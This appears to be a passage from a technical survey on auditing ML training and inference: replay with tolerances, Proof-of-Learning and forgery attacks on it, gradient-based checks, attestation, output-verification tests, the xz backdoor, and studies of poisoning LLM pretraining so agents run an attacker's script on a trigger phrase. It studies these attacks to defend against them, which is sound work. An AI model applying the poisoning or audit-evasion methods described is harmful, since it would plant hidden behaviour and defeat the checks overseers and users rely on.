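Xia and colleagues estimate that Liao and colleagues' proofs take about a thousand times the computing resources of the training step. At the fastest of those speeds, proving a 300-step run with one example per step would take ten hours, not counting the commitments. Replay is much faster. In the ReplayAudit tests, replaying a 32-example step on a 7-billion-weight model took about 3.6 seconds. Akgül and colleagues' times are much lower than the other LoRA results, but without knowing the model's size, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from a better method.

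In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the provider commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the texts, so the provider can't tune the model to them. The computation needed doesn't depend on how long the training took. They estimate 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model, based on timing the main operations separately and adding up the results. But the proof doesn't check the updates that produced the model, and a back door that responds to one secret phrase would probably not noticeably change the loss on ordinary texts.

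Proofs also don't fit existing training runs well. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured all convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers first, so a provider who trained with ordinary floating-point numbers couldn't use these systems to prove that the run produced the final weights bit for bit.

A provider could reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of steps. Xia and colleagues describe an earlier system, VeriML, that works this way. At the slowest speed that Liao and colleagues measured, proving ten steps would take about 40 minutes, plus the time for commitments. The client wouldn't have to show the data to an auditor, but if one step in 200 were bad, a sample of ten would have only a 5% chance of including it.

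## Accepting a near match instead of an exact one

Refereed delegation and the audits that Xia and colleagues tested both treat a single wrong bit as a failure. An auditor who can't reproduce the provider's exact bits can still replay a step, measure how much the result differs from the recorded one, and attribute a small difference to rounding. The tolerance is the largest difference the auditor accepts.

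With any tolerance, an auditor risks rejecting honest work or accepting a deliberate change to the weights. Suppose honest replays of a step on other GPUs usually land within 0.002 of the recorded weights but occasionally differ by as much as 0.004. With a tolerance of 0.003, the auditor will reject some honest work. A tolerance of 0.01 accepts all the honest work, but it also accepts weights that a provider has deliberately shifted by 0.008, twice the largest honest error. If a shift of 0.003 is enough to do harm, any tolerance wide enough to accept all the honest work will also accept a harmful change.

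### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for developers to prove that they trained a model, for example in a dispute with someone who stole it. The developer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples each step used, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. The developer then encrypts the record for the auditor, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that a thief can't copy it and claim to have been first.

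The auditor checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. The auditor then loads one saved state, repeats the next k steps, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the recorded weights W. The stretch passes if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few training updates. This is generous, because a provider who left out one average-sized update would end up close to the limit.

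To save work, the auditor replays only the largest recorded changes in each pass through the data, where a forged record is most likely to show a jump. This doesn't establish that the record is valid under the definition in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), which requires every step to be within the tolerance.

Several of the scheme's designers later helped to break it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues, which forges a training record whose every stretch stays within the tolerance. Suppose a stolen model has a single weight, equal to 1, and the tolerance δ is 0.1. The thief writes a record that starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per stretch, reaching 1 after 20 stretches, and supplies doctored data that barely change the weight in training. An auditor who replays the first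 stretch gets about 0, while the record has 0.05. That difference is within the tolerance, as it is for the other 19 stretches, so the record passes even though the thief never trained the model.

Zhang and colleagues' attack assumed a loose test that let the weights differ by up to 10% after 100 steps. When Fang and colleagues tightened this to 1% after 10 steps, the attack no longer worked. They then found attacks that needed less computation and worked whatever settings the auditor chose. Rounding noise varies during training, so a fixed tolerance is too loose at some points. An attacker who knows that the auditor will replay the largest updates can also include a few large genuine ones and fabricate the rest.

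They also proved that for any share of honest steps the auditor wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that achieves it. Finding that tolerance requires knowing how the noise behaves on the provider's hardware and software, which remains an open problem. As a partial remedy, they made the tolerance depend on the size of the update by requiring the difference between the recorded and replayed updates to be smaller than either update. This also keeps the angle between the two updates below 60 degrees. The rule stopped every attack known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would stop others. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists making the scheme withstand attack as an open problem.

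*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a different approach called proof-of-training-data. Models temporarily overfit to examples they have recently seen, so an auditor can test a saved model for this overfitting to judge whether a given example was in the training data. The trainer also commits to the random seed in advance. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught all the known attacks on Proof-of-Learning. But the overfitting test doesn't replay the training, so a provider who used the declared data could pass it and still have changed the updates.

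### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the replay but compares gradients instead of weights. After replaying an interval, the auditor computes one gradient from the replayed weights at the end of the interval and another from the provider's, using the same batch of examples, and compares the two gradients number by number. Two weight changes of the same size can affect a model very differently, and the gradients reflect this. Because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few numbers, OVIG sets separate limits at 23 percentiles of the differences, including one for the median and another for the largest.

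The researchers set these limits by running the first part of an honest training job on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and measuring how far the gradients differed. They tripled the limits for the attack tests.

The first tests covered four ways of saving work or tampering: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and altering the input data. OVIG rejected every attacked interval and no honest ones. With one-step intervals, the average differences ranged from about 700 to 2.4 million times the limits.

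The harder test involved a provider who knew the limits and stayed just inside them. The provider made a small change to each update to try to make the model give chosen wrong answers on examples where it was already nearly undecided. Without limits, the attack succeeded on 86% of the examples for Qwen3-4B, a language model, and on all of them for the image model ResNet-152 and the text classifier BERT-large. With OVIG's limits, it never succeeded. The researchers repeated the test with a limit on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, and calibrated that limit the same way. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with different numbers of steps between saved states.

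| Check and model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance, BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Weight distance, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| Weight distance, ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OVIG, all three models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Testing the finished model wouldn't have exposed the attack. In a longer run without limits, the attack changed all ten chosen answers of the image model, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points. A simplified version of the overfitting check let through 86% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B, the same share as with no check.

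With fixed training settings, OVIG rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps, even before the researchers tripled the limits. They also reused limits from one setup in another. In the worst case, the tripled limits from a set of math problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals (1.1%) on a set of general instructions. The same test in the other direction produced no rejections.

These rates are for single intervals, and a provider fails the whole audit if any sampled interval fails. One setting that Su and colleagues recommend samples 25 intervals. If each had an independent 1.1% chance of a false rejection, an honest provider would fail about 24% of audits. The auditor should therefore recalibrate for each new dataset, which adds work.

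Auditing reportedly adds 14.3% to the computation needed for training when a committee of five auditors checks 5% of the 2,000-step intervals. This figure excludes calibration and comes from fine-tuning only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. The 0% attack success rate applies only to intervals that the committee replays. With 5% of intervals checked, a provider who tampers with a single interval has a 95% chance that nobody will replay it.

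OVIG doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's saved averages or changes that don't show up in the gradients, and it doesn't keep the data private during an audit. It also requires whoever calibrates the limits and a majority of the committee to be honest. Inflated limits would let the provider make larger deviations without failing the check. Replay on identical hardware needs no calibration, and anyone with the same record can repeat the comparison.

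### Replaying blocks inside protected hardware

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a client who pays to fine-tune a model whose weights the provider keeps secret. Their system, AFTune, replays parts of the training on the provider's premises, inside an enclave that can read the weights but reports to the client only whether the check passed.

AFTune's enclave had 16 GB of memory, too little to check a whole training step of a large language model. AFTune therefore divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. During training, the provider saves and hashes each block's inputs and outputs. When the client later picks a block to check, the enclave verifies the hashes, repeats the block's calculations and accepts the results if they match the saved outputs within a tolerance. Each block's outputs are the next block's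 inputs, so the blocks form a chain back to the client's data and the original model, whose hash the provider published beforehand.

Recording made training 11% to 36% slower on language models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Larger blocks reduced this slowdown, but they also gave rounding differences more steps and layers to build up over, so the tolerance had to be looser.

AFTune can also check a finished model's answers, and there the number format mattered more. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, differences between honest runs were often about as large as the smallest hidden changes that altered the model's prediction, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the honest differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest such change. The researchers therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers.

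Training was easier to check. Even with bfloat16, planting a back door or a chosen wrong answer took a weight change orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest runs. But Jin and colleagues worked out the size of a change made all at once, and didn't test a provider who spreads it over many blocks and stays within the tolerance in each.

### Judging a run by its statistics

Nguyen and colleagues' SciCheck framework combines replay with a statistical test. The auditor trains a reference model and records statistics about its gradients at every step. Software then tests whether the provider's reported statistics look like those of honest training.

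One of these statistics is the square of the gradient's average entry, divided by the average of the squared entries. If a provider flips the signs of a randomly chosen share s of the entries, the statistic falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its original value. That is 64% when s is 10% and 16% when s is 30%. The software rejects a run if the statistic is below 40% of the auditor's own value, so it caught every run with 30% of the signs flipped but missed most of those with 10%.

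However, the provider writes these statistics and can copy them from genuine training. None of the statistical detectors the researchers tried could distinguish runs with copied statistics from honest ones much better than chance. SciCheck therefore also replays ten random stretches of 50 steps each, and these replays accounted for most of its accuracy.

SciCheck measures replay error as a share of the distance the weights moved during the replayed stretch of training. It sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error in replays of the auditor's own run, with a small minimum. For an image network whose GPU operations didn't give repeatable bits, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across runs. At 0.84, the recorded weights could be wrong by most of the distance they were supposed to have moved and still pass.

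The replays rejected about 3% of this network's honest runs. They also accepted a stretch in which the provider had computed 35 of the 50 steps and faked the rest, because the error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65. With the statistical test included, SciCheck rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. The largest model had only about 500,000 weights. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model once, mainly because of the reference run.

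### Is exactness worth its cost?

Xia and colleagues require identical bits because a provider can accumulate small shifts, each within the tolerance, into a large one. The evidence supports this concern when auditors measure the distance between weights. The stolen-model attack accumulates small shifts this way, and in tests by Su and colleagues, the limit on weight distance allowed more manipulation as the intervals grew longer.

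OVIG's results are the best evidence on the other side, because the provider in that test attacked 100 steps in a row. The pushes that fit within the limits were typically about 70,000 times too small to change an answer. But OVIG's cost estimate assumes a run of a million steps, 10,000 times as long. If the pushes added up steadily over such a run, they would use up most or all of that margin. Later training without attacks might undo some of them, but nobody has tested this.

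The reasons for allowing a tolerance are mainly practical. Su and colleagues consider exact replay difficult to combine with optimized training on different kinds of hardware, and Jin and colleagues want providers to keep their ordinary software. On matching hardware, though, it is doubtful that a tolerance saves time, because the 13% to 50% slowdown that Xia and colleagues measured on a 7-billion-weight model overlaps with AFTune's 11% to 36% on models of similar size or larger.

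AFTune needs exact replay for part of its work. To save storage, the provider can keep only some of the checkpoints and recompute the others when the client asks for a block. The enclave checks the recomputed state against the original hash, so every bit has to match. For layers it can't replay exactly, the provider has to save every checkpoint.

The practical case for accepting a near match is stronger when the auditor has different hardware, because RepOps makes training much slower and CertiSum works only with 4-bit and similar formats. A client who mainly worries that a contractor will skip work could reasonably choose a tolerance, since such shortcuts exceeded the limits by a factor of hundreds or more in OVIG's tests. A client who worries that a provider would use a whole training run to steer the model toward a back door has good reason to require an exact match despite these drawbacks.

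## Confirming that the running system is the replayed one

If the replay matches, the auditor of the password server has a verified copy of the program and its settings, but customers send their passwords to a different machine.

To find out what that machine is running, the auditor needs evidence from the machine itself. Its hardware can send evidence of what the machine loaded, a process called remote attestation. If the program gives repeatable answers, the auditor can also compare the machine's answers with those of the verified copy.

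### Hashing each component before it runs

A server starts in stages. The firmware loads the kernel, and the kernel loads the server program. In a measured boot, the machine hashes each component before running it and adds the hash to a protected register, a small piece of memory in the processor or a security chip. Software can't set this register to a value of its choice. It can only trigger the update

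new = H(old, measurement)

where H is a hash function, old is the register's current value and measurement is the hash of the next component. The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.

The machine also keeps an event log, an ordinary list of the components and their hashes. When an auditor asks for proof, the hardware signs the register's value together with a random number the auditor has just chosen, so the operator can't reuse an old signature. The auditor then replays the log, starting from the register's initial value and applying the update once for each entry. The result must equal the signed value, and every hash in the log must be on the auditor's list of approved components.

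Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so in this example H(old, measurement) is the last three digits of 7 × old + measurement, and the register starts at 0. The table shows a normal start and one with an altered kernel.

| Component | Hash, normal start | Register | Hash, altered kernel | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 305 | 189 | 306 | 190 |
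| Server program | 760 | 083 | 760 | 090 |

If the operator of the altered machine hands over an accurate log, replaying it produces the signed value, 090, but the log contains 306, which isn't on the auditor's list. If the operator changes 306 to 305 in the log, the replay produces 083, which doesn't match the signed value.

The altered kernel can't undo this, because the firmware added the kernel's hash to the register before the kernel started. Under the toy rule, the kernel could bring the register back to 083 by reporting 753 as the hash of the server program, but with a real hash function nobody could work out what value to report.

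*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes measured boot on current AMD and Intel server processors, where a separate security processor starts the chain by measuring the firmware. The measurements also cover the kernel's command line, because an option passed at start-up can switch off a security feature without changing the kernel file. Each release has one or more acceptable final values, and there are few enough in total that the verifier can check the signed value against a list of them without needing the event log.

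### What can change after start-up

The register shows what the machine loaded, but a system can change without loading a new measured component. The password server's lockout limit is in its database, for example, so an administrator can raise it to 99 without changing the register.

| What changes | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | An attacker uses a bug to alter the program while it runs | Blocking new code after start-up, though an attacker may still misuse the approved code |
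| Configuration | An administrator edits a setting in the database | Hashing the settings and logging each change |
| Plug-ins | The program downloads an extension and runs it | Adding the extension's hash to the register before it runs |
| Remote settings | The provider's control server turns on a feature that was already in the approved program | Signing and logging every setting that the server sends |

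The provider could also run the replayed system on one machine for auditors and serve customers from machines running something else. To prevent this, customers need to know that the machine receiving their data is the one that produced the attestation.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The customer's own device checks the server before sending anything:

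1. Apple enters the hashes of each software release in a public, append-only log.
2. It also publishes the software itself, so that researchers can inspect it.
3. Each server provides an attestation of the software it has loaded.
4. The customer's device looks for the attested hashes in the log and encrypts the request so that only servers with a match can read it.

A server with unlisted software can't decrypt the request. To limit later changes, the servers run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and the list of approved code can't change while a server is running. The servers also have no remote command line that an administrator could use to bypass these limits.

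Some settings control how a server behaves after it starts. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a revised contents list for Apple's security guide that includes two examples, "runtime-configurable properties" and files sent from the cloud. An auditor would therefore need to know which of these settings can change and what effect they can have.

The public log links the running server to a published file, but it doesn't link that file to its source code. Apple publishes source for only some security-critical parts, so outsiders can't rebuild the whole system as they could an Arch Linux package. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging a release, so devices may send requests to software that no outside researcher has inspected. Apple couldn't secretly remove the release from the log afterward, which makes a deliberate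 back door riskier for the company but doesn't prevent one.

Customers also have to trust Apple's handling of the hardware. The company inspects each server and issues a certificate for it, and an outside observer monitors the process. According to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young examined management's claims about its controls over this provisioning system for the year to April 2026. When Google first released a similar service, Private AI Compute, it relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and planned to add more attestation later. Even a thorough review of this kind doesn't let customers check which software is handling their current request.

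In June 2026 Apple extended its service to Google's data centers, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a public-style ledger of this hardware that nobody can alter unnoticed. For parts that could leak customers' data, the software attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so breaking one vendor's protection isn't enough to forge it. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

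Approved software can still have flaws. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* makes this point about attestation in general. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reported that a researcher earned a reward for finding a flaw in the start-up checks of Apple's service.

### Attesting a build instead of repeating it

Attestation can also help show that a compiled file came from its declared source. Confidential.ai, where Arko and Asad work, develops Kettle, a program that builds software inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory so that the host computer can't read or secretly alter it.

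Before the build, Kettle hashes the source, the dependencies, and the compiler and other tools, and puts the hashes in a Merkle tree. A new virtual machine starts with a measured boot, checks the inputs and builds the software. Kettle then records the root of the tree and the hash of each output file. The hardware signs a hash of this record, along with the boot measurement and a one-time number from whoever requested the build.

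To check a file, a user verifies the signature, looks up the boot measurement in a list of approved ones, and compares the file's hash with the one in the record. Nobody has to repeat the build, so the method also works for software that differs slightly each time it is built, like the more than 6,000 packages that failed to match in the Nix study.

| | Rebuilding | Attested build with Kettle |
|---|---|---|
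| Whom the user trusts | At least one rebuilder who is independent of the provider | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access to the machine |
| Tools that could hide a back door | The rebuilders' compilers and operating systems | The compiler, the virtual machine's software and the processor's firmware |
| Does the build have to be reproducible? | Yes | No |
| Who needs to see the source | The rebuilders | The protected machine, and anyone who wants to review the code |
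| Work for each check | A complete build | One signature and a few hashes |

Like rebuilding, an attested build can't detect a back door in the declared source. It also can't detect one added by a compiler like Thompson's, because Kettle records the compiler's hash without checking what the compiler does.

Attested builds still depend on reproducible builds in one respect, because users have to know which boot measurement a genuine copy of Kettle should produce. Arko and Asad therefore made Kettle and its virtual machine reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them once per release and calculate the expected measurement.

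A project's build scripts run in the same virtual machine as Kettle, so a malicious dependency might be able to interfere with Kettle's record of the build. An earlier system protects its recording program by confining the build to a sandbox, but Kettle doesn't have this yet. For a project whose builds are already reproducible, independent rebuilders seem safer, with attestation as an addition.

### Attacks by someone with access to the hardware

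In 2025 several groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections that attestation depends on. SecurityWeek reports that one of these attacks works on current Intel and AMD processors and also affects attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on those processors. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research hasn't changed this position. Arko and Asad also exclude physical attacks.

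Attestation therefore guards much better against a remote intruder, or an administrator working over the network, than against a provider who owns the machine and is willing to tamper with it. Intel notes that, during attestation, owners can identify the machines they control. An auditor could use this to accept attestations only from machines in a building with good physical security, but would have to trust whoever guards it.

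### Repeating a model's answers

For AI models, the auditor can also run a check that doesn't depend on protected hardware. If the provider declares the weights, prompt, sampling settings and random seed, the auditor can test whether they produce the recorded answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this check that tolerates rounding differences.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. A common way to choose a token is to add random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each score and pick the token with the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so only one choice is correct, apart from rounding differences.

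The auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model, which is faster than generating the answer again. At each position, the auditor finds the token that should have won and calculates

gap = (its score + T × its noise) − (score of the provider's token + T × that token's noise)

where T is the temperature. Suppose T is 1, "blue" has a score of 1.5 and noise of 0.9, and "red" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.1. The totals are 2.4 and 2.1, so the model should have written "blue". If the provider's answer says "blue", the gap is 0. If it says "red", the gap is 0.3. Rounding can change the winner when two totals are almost equal, but then the gap is tiny. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

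In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens in honest runs matched exactly. The check could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the declared 16-bit one almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8-bit numbers, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types, the basic check couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the largest model, but it could with a few thousand tokens when the auditor had the provider's hardware and software.

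Auditors without the seed can measure how likely each answer is under the declared model, but a provider can cheat on this test. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its answers looked as likely, on average, as those of the declared model. The likelihood test then did little better than chance, while the check that uses the seed still worked.

They also tested a check in which the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal numbers with each answer. It detected 4-bit weights after two tokens. The fingerprints show that the provider ran the declared model on the text, but not that the model generated the text, because the provider could write any text, run the model over it and send the genuine fingerprints that result.

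### Getting identical bits from an ordinary service

Karvonen and colleagues allow for rounding because they consider exact repetition rarely achievable. They cite a test that sent the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. But Cankaya, in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that outputs usually repeated exactly if the settings stayed fixed. He ran many models on rented NVIDIA GPUs with standard software, without turning on any determinism options. Different cards of the same type also produced identical bits. The exceptions were some models with weights stored as whole numbers, whose software used atomic additions.

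These findings don't conflict, because a busy service keeps changing one of the settings, the batch size. Cankaya concludes that an auditor can reproduce an output exactly if the provider avoids atomic additions and records:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the provider divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step.

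Along with the prompt and sampling settings, the auditor needs the batch size, which adds one number per step. The content of the other requests in the batch didn't affect the result, so the auditor doesn't need to see other customers' prompts.

Rounding can also reveal work that the provider didn't declare. If a provider secretly adds requests to a batch, the larger batch may change the last bits of the declared answers. But some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the models were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

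Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates four types of NVIDIA GPU. It covers all the operations in a small language model, including attention, whereas Badash and colleagues' Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication. Cankaya's emulator matched the GPUs' intermediate results exactly in tests of individual blocks.

Emulation is slow, but the auditor can check a random sample, as with training steps. If 0.1% of the provider's records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 average-length exchanges a day for a model with 100 billion active weights, allowing for a tenfold slowdown from emulation. Longer texts and ten times as many samples could require 2,750 processors. The study covers only NVIDIA GPUs and finished models, so it doesn't show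 that ordinary training is equally repeatable.

### Detecting a substitute from text alone

Most customers don't get a seed or a batch size. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways a provider could exploit this. It might use a compressed copy of the model, send some requests to a cheaper model, or recognize a benchmark and answer it with the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test to detect whether a provider substitutes another model on some requests. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights but receives only text from the provider. Honest providers often choose their own temperature or add a default system prompt (instructions given before the user's message), which tends to shift all the answers together. A substitute model instead produces individual answers that are very improbable under the advertised model.

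The auditor first scores each answer by how many standard deviations more or less surprising it is than what the advertised model would typically write. To remove the shift that affects all the answers, the auditor then chooses the temperature that brings the average score as close as possible to zero. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. The provider fails if there are more of them than honest settings would normally produce.

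The researchers tested this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and at most 6.9% of audits of any one service gave a false alarm. When they replaced a tenth of the answers to 200 requests with answers from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU.

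The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's platform with typical user settings. The test never detected this substitute when it wrote a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter. With a false alarm rate of 6.9%, an honest provider has a 58% chance of failing at least one of twelve monthly audits, if the audits are independent. A failed audit is therefore a good reason to ask for seeds and logs, but weak evidence of cheating.

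### A bug that changed Claude's answers for weeks

Karvonen and colleagues describe a deployed model that changed without announcement. A bug in Anthropic's service, undetected for weeks, systematically prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen. Claude sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters and made obvious syntax errors in code.

Replaying Claude's training or checking the hash of its weights would not have exposed the bug, because the fault was in how the service chose tokens. Attestation would have passed if the servers were running the release Anthropic intended. Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers would probably have matched too, since the model could process the strange text correctly.

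The check with a declared seed would have been the right one. Whenever the service excluded the token it should have chosen, the replay would have chosen that token, and the gap would often have been large. The auditor would have needed a separate, correct program for choosing tokens, because a replay with the faulty one could have repeated the error. The same check can expose a secret change to the system prompt, since the model's scores depend on every instruction it receives. *API-TAIL* is less suitable for that purpose because it is designed to allow undisclosed system prompts.

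Claude's weights are secret, so customers couldn't have run the replay themselves. Anthropic could have run it on a small sample of its own traffic, or let an outside auditor do so on its premises.

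## Harmful changes that an exact replay accepts

Suppose a developer adds a second, secret password to the password server's source code and declares the change as a routine bug fix. Everyone who compiles that source will get a file identical to the official one, which also contains the secret password. An exact replay reproduces whatever is in the declared inputs, so a match doesn't show that those inputs are harmless.

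An attacker who expects a replay can hide the harm in the source code, the training data, the random numbers or a tool that all the auditors use. If the attacker is an outsider, the provider and the auditor can both be honest and still approve the result.

### The xz back door

xz is a compression program that Linux distributions use to unpack source code. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of its maintainer, got permission to change the code, and hid a back door in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. According to Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, an attacker who logged in with a particular key could then run any command on the machine.

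The source of xz was in a public repository on GitHub. For each version, the project also published a release archive, a packed copy of the source with some ready-made build scripts added, and many distributions compiled xz from that. Jia Tan split the back door between the two:

- The repository and the archive both had the malicious machine code, scrambled inside two compressed files that looked like samples for testing xz.
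- Only the archive had a few extra lines in a build script, which started the process of unpacking that code and adding it to xz's compression library.

Someone who read only the repository would have seen two test files and nothing that ran them. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the email that revealed the attack, Freund (2024) points out that version 5.6.0 didn't even use these files in a test.

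A rebuilder who started from the archive and closely copied the distribution's build conditions would have got the same library, with the back door in it. xz builds reproducibly, and when Malka rebuilt it from 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection, it matched every time. The malicious script installed the back door only on Intel-compatible Linux machines, and only while building a package for Debian or for distributions that use the RPM format, such as Fedora. Someone who compiled xz by hand would therefore have got a clean library. Freund thought the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

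Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the back door because it slowed logins. Logins through ssh, the standard program for remote access, were using a lot of processor time on his Debian machines, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A refused login took 0.807 seconds with the back door and 0.299 without it. Debian and several other distributions modify ssh in a way that also loads the library from xz, which ssh doesn't use directly. Freund traced the delay to that library and published his findings on March 29, 2024, when the affected xz releases had mostly reached only pre-release versions of distributions.

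The back door also seemed to detect some debugging tools, including rr, the recorder described earlier, and to stay inactive while they were running. If so, a recording made with rr would have captured an ordinary login, and every replay would have repeated it.

### Building from both sources

Malka, who works on NixOS, argues that a distribution could have caught the back door automatically by building xz once from the archive and once from GitHub's copy of the repository, then comparing the two libraries. Comparing the archive directly with the repository doesn't work well, because legitimate archives often include extra generated scripts and manuals so that users need fewer tools, but these additions shouldn't change the compiled program.

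NixOS can't stop using the archive, because building xz from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, and building autoconf requires xz. NixOS therefore has to build xz from the archive first and use that copy to build the other tools before it can build xz again from the repository.

Malka first tried this on a clean version of xz, then on version 5.6.1, which had the back door. The libraries matched both times. The malicious script had checked for a variable that RPM builds set, hadn't found it on NixOS, and so hadn't changed the library. When Malka set the variable himself, the libraries differed. The one from the archive was 258 KB instead of 210 KB and had an extra function that investigators had already linked to the back door.

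The comparison works once the back door is active, but Malka admits in a footnote that it would not have caught the xz back door on NixOS. The comparison could probably have caught it on Debian or Fedora if their developers had built both versions under their own packaging conditions, though Malka didn't test this.

Jia Tan had permission to change the repository and could also have put the extra lines there, which would have made the two builds match. Anyone reading the repository could then have seen them, which is presumably why Jia Tan left them out. Malka also points out that the first copy of xz helps to build the second and could in theory tamper with it, much as Thompson's compiler did. He thinks such an attack would be too complex to worry about here.

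A simpler remedy is to build from the repository wherever possible. Reproducible Builds (2024) reported that many distributions' packages were already built this way and expected the xz attack to speed up the change. The database project PostgreSQL keeps its archives but makes them reproducible, so anyone can regenerate an archive from the repository and compare the two. This approach depends on each project's maintainers, and one of the xz maintainers was the attacker.

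### Poisoned data that the provider declares

An attacker can plant a back door in a language model by adding training documents that teach it to react to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If the declared training data includes these documents, an exact replay produces the same weights, with the same back door.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned training documents it takes to make a model misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. With 100 documents,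 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

A back door that makes a model write gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers chose it because it is easy to measure. They didn't test whether later stages of training would remove it. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

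In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous back door and put their models through the later stages of training too. They trained agents that type commands on a user's computer. The poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a software fix, but stated that file paths containing a certain company's name require downloading and running a script from the attacker's address. These documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all later training used clean data.

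The researchers gave each request to the finished agent 32 times. The model with 4 billion weights issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the requests that mentioned such a path. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5%. It was 1.4% in a single training run that used the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

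If the documents that create a back door are in the declared data, replaying all of Open-1B's steps would reproduce their effect without any mismatch. Donaghy and colleagues cite the work by Souly and colleagues as a reason for exact replay, because looser checks can miss a back door that needs only a few documents. That argument holds for documents that a provider leaves out of the declared data. Xia and colleagues state that ReplayAudit cannot detect harmful data that the client has committed to, and they included such data in their simulations as a negative control.

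Somebody therefore has to review the data, which is difficult at this scale. If all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, a reviewer would have to read roughly 1.4 million randomly chosen documents from the largest model's training data for a 90% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned ones. Software could find gibberish much faster, but plausible technical prose is harder to filter out.

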